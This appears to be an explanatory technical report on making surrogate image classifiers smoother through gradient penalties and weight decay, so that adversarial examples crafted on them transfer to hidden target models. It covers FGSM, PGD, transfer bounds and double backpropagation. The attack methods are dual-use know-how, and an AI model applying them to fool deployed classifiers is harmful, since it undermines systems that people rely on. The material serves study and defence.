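# Input-gradient penalties, Jacobian penalties and weight decay on surrogate models for transfer attacks

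## Transfer attacks and what it means to smooth a surrogate

A transfer attack tries to fool a machine-learning model that the attacker cannot inspect. The attacker trains a substitute model, called the surrogate (or source model in some papers), computes inputs that fool it, and sends those inputs to the hidden model, called the target, in the hope that they fool it too. Much of the research on improving these attacks looks for better ways to compute the inputs. The methods in this report instead change how the attacker trains the surrogate. They add a term to the training objective that is meant to make the surrogate smoother, so that its output changes less, or less abruptly, as the input image changes.

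Transfer attacks use adversarial examples, which are ordinary inputs with a small change deliberately chosen to make a model give the wrong answer. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the standard example of a network that labels one photograph "panda" but gives a different label to a second photograph that a human can't tell apart from the first. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) brought the effect to wide notice. It also reported that the same perturbation could make a different network, trained on a different subset of the data, misclassify the input. Every transfer attack depends on this finding.

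### Crafting an example from a gradient

Training adjusts a classifier's weights to lower a loss, a number that is small when the classifier gives the correct class a high probability. An attacker can run the same calculus on the image instead. Holding the weights fixed, the attacker computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every pixel. This is the input gradient, and it gives the direction in which to change each pixel so that the loss goes up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned it into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

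$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its true class and $L$ the loss. Every pixel moves by the same amount $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its derivative. The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker allows, and a budget of 8/255 means that no pixel may move by more than 8 of the 255 steps between black and white. (Other norms are possible. Some studies cap the Euclidean length of the whole change, for example.)

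Changes this small do damage because their effects add up across pixels. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the step shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels even though the change to each pixel stays the same size. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy showed this effect on a logistic regression that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean digits to 99% after one step with $\epsilon$ set to a quarter of the pixel range.

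That attack is untargeted, since any wrong answer counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong class in advance and changes the pixels to lower the loss for that class. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives both formulas, which differ only in the sign of the step and the label inside the loss. Targeted attacks are harder when there are many classes, but with only two classes they are the same as untargeted attacks.

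One large step is only as good as the gradient at the starting image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\left(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\right)$$

The step size $\alpha$ is smaller than the budget, and the projection $\Pi$ brings the image back within the budget whenever a step takes it outside. For a per-pixel budget, this means clipping each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes PGD as more powerful than the single-step attack, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) cites earlier work in which repeated clipped steps outperformed a single step.

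### Surrogate, target and success rate

Both attacks need the model's gradient, and computing it requires the model's weights. Many online services disclose neither. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) considers the strict case in which the attacker does not know the target's type or training data and cannot query it. The attacker must instead collect similar data, train a surrogate on it and attack the surrogate. In the paper's experiment on handwritten 8s and 9s, the target was trained on 5,900 images and the surrogate on 5,900 others. Simple, strongly regularized surrogates did about as well with a fifth of that data.

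The transfer success rate is the share of examples crafted on the surrogate that fool the target, but studies count it differently. Demontis and colleagues report the target's error rate on the crafted images, which includes images the target would have got wrong anyway. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) counts a transfer as successful only if both models are right about the clean image and wrong about the perturbed one. Rates from the two papers therefore can't be compared directly.

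Much of the evidence on smoothing surrogates comes from Zhang and colleagues alone. They worked with CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of the larger ImageNet collection at 224 × 224 pixels. Their surrogates with standard training (on clean images, with none of the added smoothness terms) give a sense of the scale:

| Surrogate with standard training | Budget | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
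|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, target ResNet50 | 4/255 | 54.3% | 18.3% |
| CIFAR-10, target ResNet50 | 8/255 | 79.9% | 39.4% |
| CIFAR-10, target ResNet50 | 16/255 | 92.8% | 55.7% |
| ImageNette, target VGG16 | 8/255 | 28.7% | 10.4% |

ResNet50 and VGG16 are two common convolutional network designs. A success rate means little without its perturbation budget, and at 16/255 on CIFAR-10 the untargeted attack's success rate is already close to its maximum.

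A fair comparison needs surrogates of similar clean accuracy, the share of unperturbed test images that a model classifies correctly. Any smoothing term, if strong enough, will push a model towards returning the same scores for every image. A model that does this is perfectly smooth but useless as a surrogate. Zhang and colleagues capped the strength of the gradient-based terms to keep accuracy above 90%.

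### The derivatives in a two-pixel classifier

A classifier for two-pixel images with two classes is enough to define what the smoothing terms act on. Let the pixels be $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1. The raw scores, called logits, are $2x_1 - x_2$ for class A and $-x_1 + x_2$ for class B. The classifier converts them into probabilities that depend only on their difference, $3x_1 - 2x_2$, and predicts A when this difference is positive. For the image (0.6, 0.5), whose true class is A, the difference is 0.8, so the classifier correctly predicts A with a probability of 0.69.

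The Jacobian of the logits is the matrix of derivatives of every logit with respect to every pixel. Here its rows are (2, −1) and (−1, 1). The usual measure of its size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is 2.65 here. Because this model is linear, the Jacobian is the same for every image, whereas in a deep network it varies.

The input gradient passes through the loss as well, so it depends on the true label and on how confident the classifier is. With the usual cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of the true class's probability) it equals −0.31 × (3, −2), or (−0.93, 0.62), where 0.31 is the probability given to the wrong class. A very confident classifier can thus have a tiny input gradient and a large Jacobian at the same image. The one-step attack uses only the signs: lower the first pixel, raise the second. With a budget of 0.2 the image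 becomes (0.4, 0.7), the difference falls to −0.2, and the answer flips to B. (A budget of 0.2 is 51/255, far more than anyone would allow on a photograph, but two pixels leave little to add up.)

The input Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, and it describes how the input gradient changes as the pixels change. Zhang and colleagues measure smoothness by its largest eigenvalue, averaged over images. The eigenvalue measures input curvature, so a smaller value means a smoother model. In the example, the eigenvalue is 0.69 × 0.31 × (3² + 2²), or about 2.8.

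All of these derivatives are taken with respect to the image, with the weights held fixed, but one can also differentiate with respect to the weights. A model is flat in weight space if its loss stays low all around the trained weights. This is a different property from smoothness in input space, even though both involve a Hessian of the same loss. In the example, the curvature with respect to the pixels is 2.8 and depends on the squared size of the weights (3, −2), while the curvature with respect to those weights is 0.13 and depends on the squared size of the image. Halving both logits leaves every decision unchanged, but it lowers the input curvature to 0.8 and slightly raises the weight curvature to 0.15.

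Smoothness in weight space and smoothness in input space may be more closely linked in deep networks. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof that encouraging small gradients with respect to the weights also encourages small gradients with respect to the input, but in their own models they found this effect marginal and unstable.

### Three smoothing terms and two ways they could help

The smoothing terms all enter training in the same form:

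$$\text{training objective} = \text{loss} + \lambda \times \text{penalty}$$

where $\lambda$ is a strength that the trainer chooses. The input-gradient penalty is the norm of the input gradient, averaged over the training images. The Jacobian penalty is the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, averaged in the same way. Weight decay penalizes the size of the weights themselves, usually as a sum of squares, and so reaches the input only indirectly. Their main rivals as ways of smoothing a surrogate are slight adversarial training, which trains on weakly perturbed images, and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), an optimizer that looks for flat regions in weight space.

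The two gradient penalties were devised to improve generalization and robustness, not for attack. Zhang and colleagues cite a 1992 paper by Harris Drucker and Yann Le Cun on generalization to unseen data for the input-gradient penalty, and later work on generalization and robustness for the Jacobian penalty. The penalties can help defend a model because when its gradient is smaller, a perturbation of a given size does less damage to that model.

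An attacker isn't trying to protect the surrogate, so a smaller gradient doesn't in itself help them. In the halved classifier, the Jacobian norm falls by half, the input gradient by about a third and the input curvature by more than two thirds. But the gradient's signs are unchanged, so the one-step attack produces exactly the same image as before. If smoothing helps transfer, it must do so by changing the gradient's direction, either at the start of the attack or along its path.

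A smoother surrogate's gradient may keep its direction along the whole perturbation. To see what happens when it does not, we can add the term $-20(x_1 - 0.6)(x_2 - 0.5)$ to class A's logit in the original classifier. At the image (0.6, 0.5), this changes neither the scores nor the input gradient, but it raises the input curvature from 2.8 to 6.3. The one-step attack now fails because the modified classifier still predicts A at (0.4, 0.7). PGD with steps of 0.04 succeeds. It starts in the same direction, but after three steps the gradient for the second pixel has reversed, so it ends at (0.4, 0.3), where the modified classifier predicts B.

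Suppose the attacker sends both examples to a target that decides by the sign of $2x_1 - 2x_2$. At the original image, the target's input gradient is almost parallel to that of either surrogate, with a cosine of 0.98. The example crafted on the straight surrogate, (0.4, 0.7), fools the target, but the one crafted on the bent surrogate, (0.4, 0.3), leaves the target's score unchanged. PGD followed a bend that exists only in the surrogate, so the attacker's perfect knowledge of the surrogate did not help.

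The other possibility is that smoothing raises gradient alignment, the cosine between the surrogate's and the target's input gradients, at the unperturbed image. For a target that decides by the sign of $3x_1 + 2x_2$, the straight surrogate has a cosine of only 0.38. Its step to (0.4, 0.7) lowers its own score by 1.0 but the target's by just 0.2, from 2.8 to 2.6. Straightening would not fix this, because the surrogate is already linear and its gradient points in the wrong direction.

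An attacker can measure the surrogate's curvature directly. Its alignment with the target depends on the target's gradient, which the attacker is assumed not to have, so the attacker cannot train for alignment directly and can only hope it arises as a side effect. How much curvature and alignment each matter should also depend on the perturbation budget. Zhang and colleagues argue that the gradient can change little within a very small budget, so its initial direction mostly determines whether the attack transfers, whereas with a larger budget it helps more if the surrogate's gradient stays stable farther from the input.

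## Why a smoother surrogate might transfer better

In the two-pixel examples, a transfer attack failed because the surrogate's gradient either pointed in the wrong direction for the target at the start or turned in a wrong direction later. A first-order calculation describes the first failure, and a second-order calculation describes the second.

### Only the direction of the surrogate's gradient matters

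Let $g_S$ and $g_T$ be the input gradients of the surrogate and the target at the same image, and let $L_T$ be the target's loss. A small perturbation $\delta$ raises $L_T$ by about $\delta \cdot g_T$, the change in each pixel times the target's derivative for that pixel, summed over all pixels. An attacker with a Euclidean budget $\epsilon$ goes the full distance along the surrogate's gradient, so $\delta = \epsilon\, g_S / \|g_S\|$. Substituting this gives

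$$\Delta L_T \approx \epsilon\, \frac{g_S \cdot g_T}{\|g_S\|} = \epsilon\, \|g_T\| \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. The length of $g_S$ has cancelled, just as it made no difference to the one-step attack in the two-pixel example.

Demontis and colleagues derive this formula and compare it with attacking the target directly, where the cosine is 1 and the loss rises by $\epsilon\|g_T\|$. To first order, the cosine is therefore the fraction of the direct attack's loss increase that the transferred attack achieves. With a per-pixel budget, the largest possible increase is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values in $g_T$, and the fraction achieved is no longer exactly the cosine. In the two-pixel example, the badly aligned pair had a cosine of 0.38, but the sign step achieved only 0.2 of the possible change in the target's score.

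Real surrogates are less aligned than that pair. Zhang and colleagues measured average cosines near 0.14, which puts the two gradients about 82 degrees apart. At that angle, a transferred step needs roughly seven times the budget of a direct one to raise the target's loss by the same amount. This alignment is still far better than chance, since a random direction in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image (32 × 32 pixels in three colours) typically has a cosine of only about 0.018 with any given gradient.

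The usual budgets are large enough for such an inefficient attack. In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) directly attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. A perturbation of Euclidean length 0.1 cut its accuracy from 77% to 38%. On images of this size, a budget of 8/255 per pixel allows a Euclidean length of up to 1.74, about seventeen times as much. However, the gradient is unlikely to stay constant over that distance.

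### Curvature matters relative to gradient length

Write $H$ for the surrogate's input Hessian. After a perturbation $\delta$ the surrogate's gradient is about $g_S + H\delta$, and the added term can be no longer than $\epsilon\|H\|$, where $\|H\|$ is the largest absolute eigenvalue. Relative to its original length, the gradient can thus change by up to about

$$r = \epsilon\, \frac{\|H\|}{\|g_S\|}$$

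If $r < 1$, the gradient turns by at most $\arcsin r$, which is 30 degrees at $r = 0.5$. If $r > 1$, it can reverse.

Surrogates should be compared by normalized curvature, which Srinivas and colleagues define as the Hessian norm $\|H\|$ divided by the gradient norm $\|g_S\|$, because raw curvature shrinks whenever the gradient shrinks. Halving the loss, for example, halves both norms but does not change the attack's path. In their CIFAR-100 networks, an input-gradient penalty cut the average Hessian norm from 6,062 to 777, nearly a factor of eight. It also cut the gradient norm from 19.7 to 8.9, so normalized curvature fell only by a factor of three, from 271 to 89.

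They also designed a network for low curvature, with activation functions that bend more gently and limits on how far each layer can stretch its input. Its gradients were slightly longer than the standard network's (22.0), but its normalized curvature was 70. The network was a poor defence, keeping 39.7% accuracy under the direct attack of length 0.1, against 37.6% for the standard network and 61.1% for the one with the gradient penalty. For an attacker, however, a steep, straight surrogate could work just as well as a shallow, straight one. Srinivas and colleagues did not craft transfer attacks on these networks, which would have cleanly tested whether straightness helps without small gradients.

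Normalized curvature is also an imperfect measure, because it counts changes in the gradient's length as well as its direction. The straight two-pixel surrogate has a normalized curvature of 2.5, although its gradient only grows 77% longer between the original image and the adversarial one and doesn't turn. The bent surrogate, whose gradient does turn, has a normalized curvature of 5.7. Halving the straight surrogate's logits lowers its normalized curvature to 1.1 without changing the adversarial image. A lower figure may therefore mean only that the model's logits have become less extreme.

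Srinivas and colleagues split the Hessian of the loss into two parts to explain why penalizing gradients also lowers curvature. One part comes from converting logits into probabilities and depends on the Jacobian. The other comes from the curvature of the logits. Many image classifiers use ReLU units, which pass positive values unchanged and set negative ones to zero. The logits of these classifiers are piecewise linear, so the second part is zero at almost every image. The logits still bend where the pieces meet, but a Hessian computed at a single image misses this. Srinivas and colleagues replaced ReLU with a slightly rounded version to give the curvature a well-defined value.

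The second-order formula gives no useful guarantee at ordinary attack budgets. With a normalized curvature of 271 and a perturbation of length 1.74, $r$ is about 470. The gradient penalty lowers it to about 156, but either value is far more than enough to allow the gradient to reverse. The exact version of the bound is even looser, since it multiplies $r$ by $e^r$ and uses the highest normalized curvature found anywhere. Srinivas and colleagues found that measured gradient changes followed the predicted trend, and that their low-curvature networks had gradients about ten times as stable as the standard ones. However, they used random noise no longer than 0.1, while attack perturbations are much longer and their direction is not random.

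The argument for smoothness also assumes that changes in the surrogate's gradient direction hurt transfer. If the target's gradient changed direction in the same way, an attack that followed those changes would benefit from them. Smoothing helps only if the changes it removes are mostly specific to the surrogate.

### Three quantities that affect transfer

Demontis and colleagues propose three measurements for explaining when attacks transfer, and one of them addresses this question of peculiarity.

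They begin with the size of the target's input gradient, the factor $\|g_T\|$ in the first-order formula. Large gradients make a target easy to fool, whatever surrogate the attacker uses. But an attacker choosing between surrogates cannot change the target's gradients.

Gradient alignment, the cosine in the same formula, does depend on the surrogate. It can also be compared across surrogates of different types, whereas Demontis and colleagues warn that the other two measures are comparable only between models trained with the same learning algorithm. A linear classifier with larger gradients than a neural network, for example, is not necessarily more vulnerable.

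Their remaining quantity is the variability of the surrogate's loss landscape. Suppose the attacker trained the surrogate again and again, each time on a fresh sample from the same source, and noted its loss at one image. The variability is the variance of those losses:

$$V(x, y) = \mathbb{E}_D\left[L_S(x,y)^2\right] - \mathbb{E}_D\left[L_S(x,y)\right]^2$$

where $\mathbb{E}_D$ is the average over training sets. If the loss changes a great deal from one training set to the next, a peak that the attack finds is probably an accident of the particular set the attacker happened to use. Demontis and colleagues illustrate this with a complex surrogate whose jagged loss traps the attack at a local peak. The resulting example fails even against the same kind of classifier trained on different data.

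Variability, $V$, is closer than curvature to what the attacker cares about, because it separates what the surrogate shares with other models from what it does not. A jagged loss that came out the same after every retraining would have high curvature and no variability, and its bends might well transfer. But $V$ is an imperfect measure. Demontis and colleagues average it over the images from which the attacks start, so it describes how the loss values differ there, not how the gradient behaves along the path. It also depends on the scale of the scores. They use the negative of the true class's score as the attack loss, so halving every surrogate's scores would cut $V$ to a quarter without changing any adversarial example. Their more strongly regularized surrogates, including networks with weight decay, tended to have lower variability and to transfer better, but regularization also changes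 alignment, so lower variability may not be the only reason.

### A lower bound on transfer

*TRS* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021) proves a lower bound on the probability that a targeted attack transfers between two models. The bound rises with gradient alignment and with the smoothness of both models. A transfer counts as successful if both models classify the clean image correctly and both assign the perturbed image to the attacker's chosen class.

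Their measure of smoothness is a single number $\beta$, the largest possible change in either model's input gradient per unit of distance between any two inputs. This bound has to hold across the whole input space, including images that look like static. No finite $\beta$ exists for a network with ReLU units, because the gradient jumps where a unit switches on or off.

Zhang and colleagues replace $\beta$ with limits on the input curvature over the data, $\sigma_S$ for the surrogate and $\sigma_T$ for the target. The proof in their appendix, for untargeted attacks, arrives at

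$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \ge 1 - \alpha - \gamma_S - \gamma_T - \frac{\epsilon(1+\alpha) - (1-\alpha)\left(c_S - \epsilon\sqrt{2 - 2R_{\min}}\right)}{\epsilon - c_T}$$

Here $\alpha$ limits the probability that the attack fails on the surrogate itself, $\gamma_S$ and $\gamma_T$ are the two models' error rates on clean images, and $R_{\min}$ is the lowest cosine between their gradients at any image in the data. The surrogate's curvature enters through $c_S$:

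$$c_S = \min_{(x,y)} \frac{\min_{y' \neq y} L_S(x+\delta, y') - L_S(x,y) - \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_S \epsilon^2}{\|g_S\|}$$

The first term in the numerator is the surrogate's loss for the most likely wrong class on the perturbed image. The target's version, $c_T$, takes the maximum over images instead of the minimum and adds the curvature term instead of subtracting it. Lowering $\sigma_S$ raises $c_S$, which raises the bound. The curvature term is again divided by the gradient's length. As a share of the budget, it is $\sigma_S\epsilon / (2\|g_S\|)$, half the relative change in the second-order formula.

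The proof starts from the four ways a transfer can fail. The surrogate may misclassify the clean image, the target may misclassify it, the perturbation $\delta$ may fail to fool the surrogate, or it may fail to fool the target. The first three have probabilities $\gamma_S$, $\gamma_T$ and at most $\alpha$, so the proof only has to bound the last. A second-order expansion of the target's loss shows that $\delta$ can fail to fool the target only if its component along the target's gradient is smaller than $c_T$. A similar expansion for the surrogate shows that a perturbation that fools it must, with high probability, have a component of at least $c_S$ along the surrogate's gradient.

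Because the cosine between the two models' gradients is at least $R_{\min}$, unit vectors along those gradients are at most $\sqrt{2 - 2R_{\min}}$ apart. Replacing one gradient with the other in the proof therefore lowers the component of $\delta$ along the gradient by at most $\epsilon$ times that distance. A standard inequality then converts a bound on the average component into a bound on the probability that the target withstands the attack.

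### The bound with numbers in it

Suppose that everything else favours the attacker. The attack always fools the surrogate and neither model ever errs on clean images, so $\alpha$, $\gamma_S$ and $\gamma_T$ are all zero. An attack that never fails on the surrogate forces $c_S$ to be at most $\epsilon$. And $c_T$ is at least zero as soon as the data contain one image that the target classifies correctly with a probability above one half and still classifies correctly after the attack. The most generous values are then $c_S = \epsilon$ and $c_T = 0$, which reduce the bound to $1 - \sqrt{2 - 2R_{\min}}$:

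| Lowest cosine between the gradients | Guaranteed transfer probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.14 | −0.31 |

The bound is positive only if the cosine exceeds 0.5 at every image, which means the gradients are less than 60 degrees apart. The measured cosines are near 0.14, and these are averages, while the bound uses the lowest value. A lower bound of −0.31 on the transfer probability is uninformative, because no probability is below zero. Yet Zhang and colleagues' standard surrogate had a 79.9% success rate against a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

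Much of the slack comes from the step in the proof that moves between the two gradients. If $\delta$ points along the surrogate's gradient and the cosine between the gradients is 0.14, its component along the target's gradient is $0.14\epsilon$, which pushes the target's loss up. The proof allows for $-0.31\epsilon$ because it has to cover every perturbation that fools the surrogate, not just the one an attacker would compute.

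The assumption that $c_S$ equals $\epsilon$ is also far too optimistic. The bound can only be positive if $c_S$ is above zero. In a problem with 100 classes, the predicted class has a probability of at least 1/100, so its loss is at most 4.6. The curvature term $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_S\epsilon^2$ has to stay below that, so at a perturbation length of 1.74 the curvature can be no more than about 3. The smoothest network that Srinivas and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100, which combined their low-curvature design with a gradient penalty, had an average Hessian norm of 154. With such a surrogate, the bound would be negative even if its gradients matched the target's perfectly.

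### The same theory, used to prevent transfer

Yang and colleagues were not trying to help attackers. They wanted to build an ensemble, a group of models that vote, whose members do not share adversarial examples, and they made the members smoother to *reduce* transfer. For this they rely on a second theorem, which puts a ceiling on targeted transfer:

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \le \frac{\xi_S + \xi_T}{L_{\min} - \epsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{1 + R_{\max}}{2}}\right) - \beta\epsilon^2}$$

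Here $\xi_S$ and $\xi_T$ are the models' average losses on clean data, $B$ limits the length of both models' gradients, $R_{\max}$ is the highest cosine between them, and $L_{\min}$ is the lowest loss that either model gives the attacker's chosen class on a clean image. A smaller $\beta$ lowers this ceiling and raises the floor set by the first theorem. On this account, smoothness ties transfer more closely to alignment without itself favouring or preventing transfer, so smooth models should share adversarial examples only if their gradients are similar.

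Their experiments on ensembles fit this reading. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble trained only to keep its members' gradients dissimilar had 0% accuracy under a 50-step attack with a budget of 0.01 of the pixel range. Adding a penalty on the members' input gradients at the training images raised accuracy to 17.1%. Penalizing the largest gradient in a small neighbourhood of each image raised it to 50.6%. However, these attacks targeted whole ensembles directly, and the penalties also made each member harder to fool, so the gains do not come from reduced transfer alone.

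The upper bound is no more useful than the lower bound at the budgets common in transfer attacks, because it applies only when its denominator is positive. With a gradient norm of 19.7, the standard network's average in Srinivas and colleagues' comparison, and a perturbation length of 1.74, the term $\epsilon B$ alone is about 34. For the denominator to be positive, the attacker's class would then need a probability below about one in $10^{15}$ on every clean image.

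Yang and colleagues train an ensemble and smooth every model in it, including whichever one serves as the target. Smaller gradients in the target directly reduce transfer, as the first-order formula shows. An attacker can smooth only the surrogate, which leaves the target's gradients as large as before but may improve or worsen the surrogate's alignment with them.

The theorems identify which properties of a surrogate could matter and whether each one raises or lowers the bound. They cannot be used to rank two surrogates, because raising a lower bound from −0.8 to −0.4 implies nothing about the actual success rate. They also cannot establish how much alignment an attacker should give up for a given reduction in curvature. Zhang and colleagues call the trade-off between alignment and curvature a conjecture, and they test it by training surrogates in different ways and measuring curvature,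 alignment and transfer success for each.

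## Input-gradient penalties and double backpropagation

Penalizing curvature directly would require second derivatives with respect to the pixels at every training step. The input-gradient penalty takes less compute and is much older.

*Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* (Drucker and Le Cun, 1992) proposed adding a term based on the Jacobian to the usual training error to help networks generalize from training data to test data. Drucker and Le Cun reasoned that a small change in the input should not change the output. Test results improved significantly across several architectures. The weights also became smaller, and the neurons operated more often in the linear part of their range. This side effect matters to an attacker because a more linear network has a gradient that changes direction less.

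### One training step

Backpropagation computes derivatives by working backwards from the loss through the layers. Double backpropagation does this twice in each training step:

1. **Forward pass.** The network computes the loss $L$ for each image in the batch.
2. **Backward pass to the input.** Backpropagation runs from the loss down to the pixels and gives the input gradient $g = \nabla_x L$. The software keeps a record of every operation in this pass.
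3. **Norm.** The trainer computes the size of $g$, for example $P = \|g\|^2$, averages it over the batch, multiplies it by the strength $\lambda$ and adds it to the loss.
4. **Backward pass to the weights.** Backpropagation computes the derivative of this total with respect to every weight. Since $P$ depends on $g$, the pass has to go back through the operations of step 2 as well as those of step 1.
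5. **Update.** The optimizer changes the weights.

Standard training skips steps 2 and 3. The penalty's contribution to the weight update is

$$\nabla_w P = 2\left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial w}\right)^{\!\top} g$$

where $\partial g/\partial w$ holds the derivative of every entry of the input gradient with respect to every weight. For a CIFAR-10 network with ten million weights, that matrix would have about 31 billion entries. Backpropagation never builds it and computes only its product with $g$, which is why the method is affordable at all.

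In the two-pixel classifier, the logit difference has weights (3, −2), and the input gradient at the image (0.6, 0.5) is (−0.93, 0.62), with length 1.118. A penalty-only update with a step size of 0.1 changes the weights to about (3.05, −1.88) and shortens the gradient to 1.041. The weight vector's length falls only from 3.61 to 3.58, and the first weight grows. Nearly nine tenths of the reduction in gradient length comes from the classifier becoming more confident about this image, as the logit difference rises from 0.80 to 0.89.

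Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, found that double backpropagation slightly more than doubled the training time per batch, while adversarial training with a one-step attack nearly tripled it. They also warned that the penalty enlarges the record of operations the software must keep, and that some software could not differentiate every operation twice.

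### Which norm, and whether to square it

Zhang and colleagues penalize the Euclidean norm of the input gradient $g$, while Ross and Doshi-Velez penalize its square. The derivative of $\|g\|^2$ is $2\|g\|$ times the derivative of $\|g\|$, so the squared penalty acts mainly on images with large gradients. The unsquared penalty weights images equally regardless of gradient size. Values of $\lambda$ are therefore not comparable between the two versions. The unsquared penalty is also less numerically stable because it has no derivative where the gradient is exactly zero.

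Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, derive the unsquared and squared penalties from two kinds of attacker. An attacker with a fixed budget $\delta$ can raise the loss by about $\delta\|g\|_*$, which leads to the unsquared penalty. If the attacker can instead move any distance $\|v\|$, but $\|v\|^2/(2\delta)$ is subtracted from the increase in loss, the largest net increase is about $\tfrac{\delta}{2}\|g\|_*^2$, which leads to the squared penalty. Both results ignore curvature. Penalizing the gradient in this way approximates adversarial training with a small budget.

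The star marks the dual norm, which is the Euclidean norm for a Euclidean budget and the $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of the absolute values) for a per-pixel budget. In the two-pixel example, the gradient's $\ell_1$ norm is 1.55, so a per-pixel budget of 0.2 should raise the loss by about 0.31. The actual rise is 0.43 because the gradient grows as the perturbation gets larger.

This reason for choosing a norm matters to a defender, but an attacker should care about how each norm changes the pattern of the gradient. An $\ell_1$ penalty pushes large and tiny pixel derivatives toward zero equally hard, so it tends to eliminate the weak ones, whereas a squared Euclidean penalty mostly shrinks the large ones. This difference could affect a sign-based attack, which moves a pixel by the full step even when its derivative is tiny. Finlay and Oberman compared the two norms for robustness but not for transfer.

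### ReLU networks and the finite-difference shortcut

In ReLU networks, double backpropagation does not account for the kinks in the loss where units switch on or off, and neither does a Hessian computed at a single image. The penalty can change the weights along currently active paths, but it does not reflect the effect of a unit that is about to switch on, even though the loss may be steep just beyond that point.

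Finlay and Oberman avoid differentiating the gradient by evaluating the loss at a second image. They compute $g$ as before, divide it by its length to get a direction $d$, and then treat $d$ as a constant. After a short step $h$ in that direction, they penalize

$$\left(\frac{L(x + hd) - L(x)}{h}\right)^2$$

The slope of the loss along its own gradient is the gradient's length, so for small $h$ this is close to $\|g\|^2$. The weight update now needs only ordinary backpropagation. The shortcut was about 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks for MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and about 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks.

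The finite-difference shortcut also picks up some of the bends that double backpropagation misses, because its step has a finite length. Take a one-pixel loss of $0.1x + 10\max(0, x - 0.505)$ at $x = 0.5$. The exact gradient is 0.1, so the squared penalty is 0.01. With $h = 0.01$, the step crosses the bend, so the quotient is 5.1 and the penalty is about 26. Finlay and Oberman regard this error as an advantage because it also discourages the loss from departing from a straight line near the image, and an attacker has the same reason to prefer the shortcut.

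They trained CIFAR-10 networks on one graphics card and ImageNet networks on four. The table gives error on clean images, counting only the top prediction for CIFAR-10 and allowing five guesses for ImageNet:

| Training | CIFAR-10 error | Hours | ImageNet error | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.4% | 2.1 | 6.9% | 20.3 |
| Squared Euclidean penalty, λ = 0.1 | 8.0% | 5.2 | 7.7% | 32.6 |
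| Squared Euclidean penalty, λ = 1 | 20.3% | 5.1 | 10.3% | 33.9 |
| Squared ℓ1 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 6.5% | 5.2 | – | – |
| Squared ℓ1 penalty, λ = 1 | 9.0% | 5.2 | – | – |
| Adversarial training, seven steps, 2/255 | 6.2% | 10.8 | – | – |
| Adversarial training, seven steps, 8/255 | 16.3% | 12.1 | – | – |

Training with the penalty takes about 2.5 times as long as standard training on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 times as long on ImageNet. The penalty can also greatly reduce clean accuracy. At $\lambda = 1$ the Euclidean version loses 16 points on CIFAR-10, far too many for a fair comparison with a standard surrogate. The $\ell_1$ version seems milder, partly because Finlay and Oberman divide the $\ell_1$ norm by the square root of the number of pixel values, so the result can never exceed the Euclidean norm.

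*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) argues that the penalty's poor reputation as a defence comes largely from ReLU. On vision transformers, a newer family of image classifiers with smooth activation functions, the penalty reached 52% robustness on ImageNet, against 56% for adversarial training with a three-step attack, and needed only 60% of the computation. This suggests that results from older ReLU networks may understate what the penalty can do for surrogates, but only a transfer experiment on models with smooth activations could establish that.

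### The confidence loophole

In the two-pixel update, most of the reduction in the gradient came from higher confidence. Taken further, a model can satisfy the penalty while becoming steeper. For a two-class logistic model, let the margin $m$ be the amount by which the true class's logit exceeds the other, and let $w$ be the weights on that difference. The loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, and its input gradient has length

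$$\|g\| = \sigma(-m)\,\|w\|$$

where $\sigma(-m) = 1/(1 + e^m)$ is the probability of the wrong class. Doubling all weights, including the constant term, doubles both $m$ and $\|w\|$. But $\sigma(-m)$ falls exponentially, so it easily outweighs the longer weight vector:

| | Original | All weights doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Margin $m$ | 5 | 10 |
| Steepness of the logit difference, $\|w\|$ | 2 | 4 |
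| Input-gradient norm | 0.0134 | 0.00018 |
| Input curvature | 0.027 | 0.0007 |
| Normalized curvature | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The penalty falls by a factor of 74, even though the logits now change twice as fast with each pixel. The ordinary loss also falls, so no term in the training objective penalizes the change. Raw curvature, which Zhang and colleagues use to measure smoothness, falls as well, so a surrogate can score as smoother just because it is more confident.

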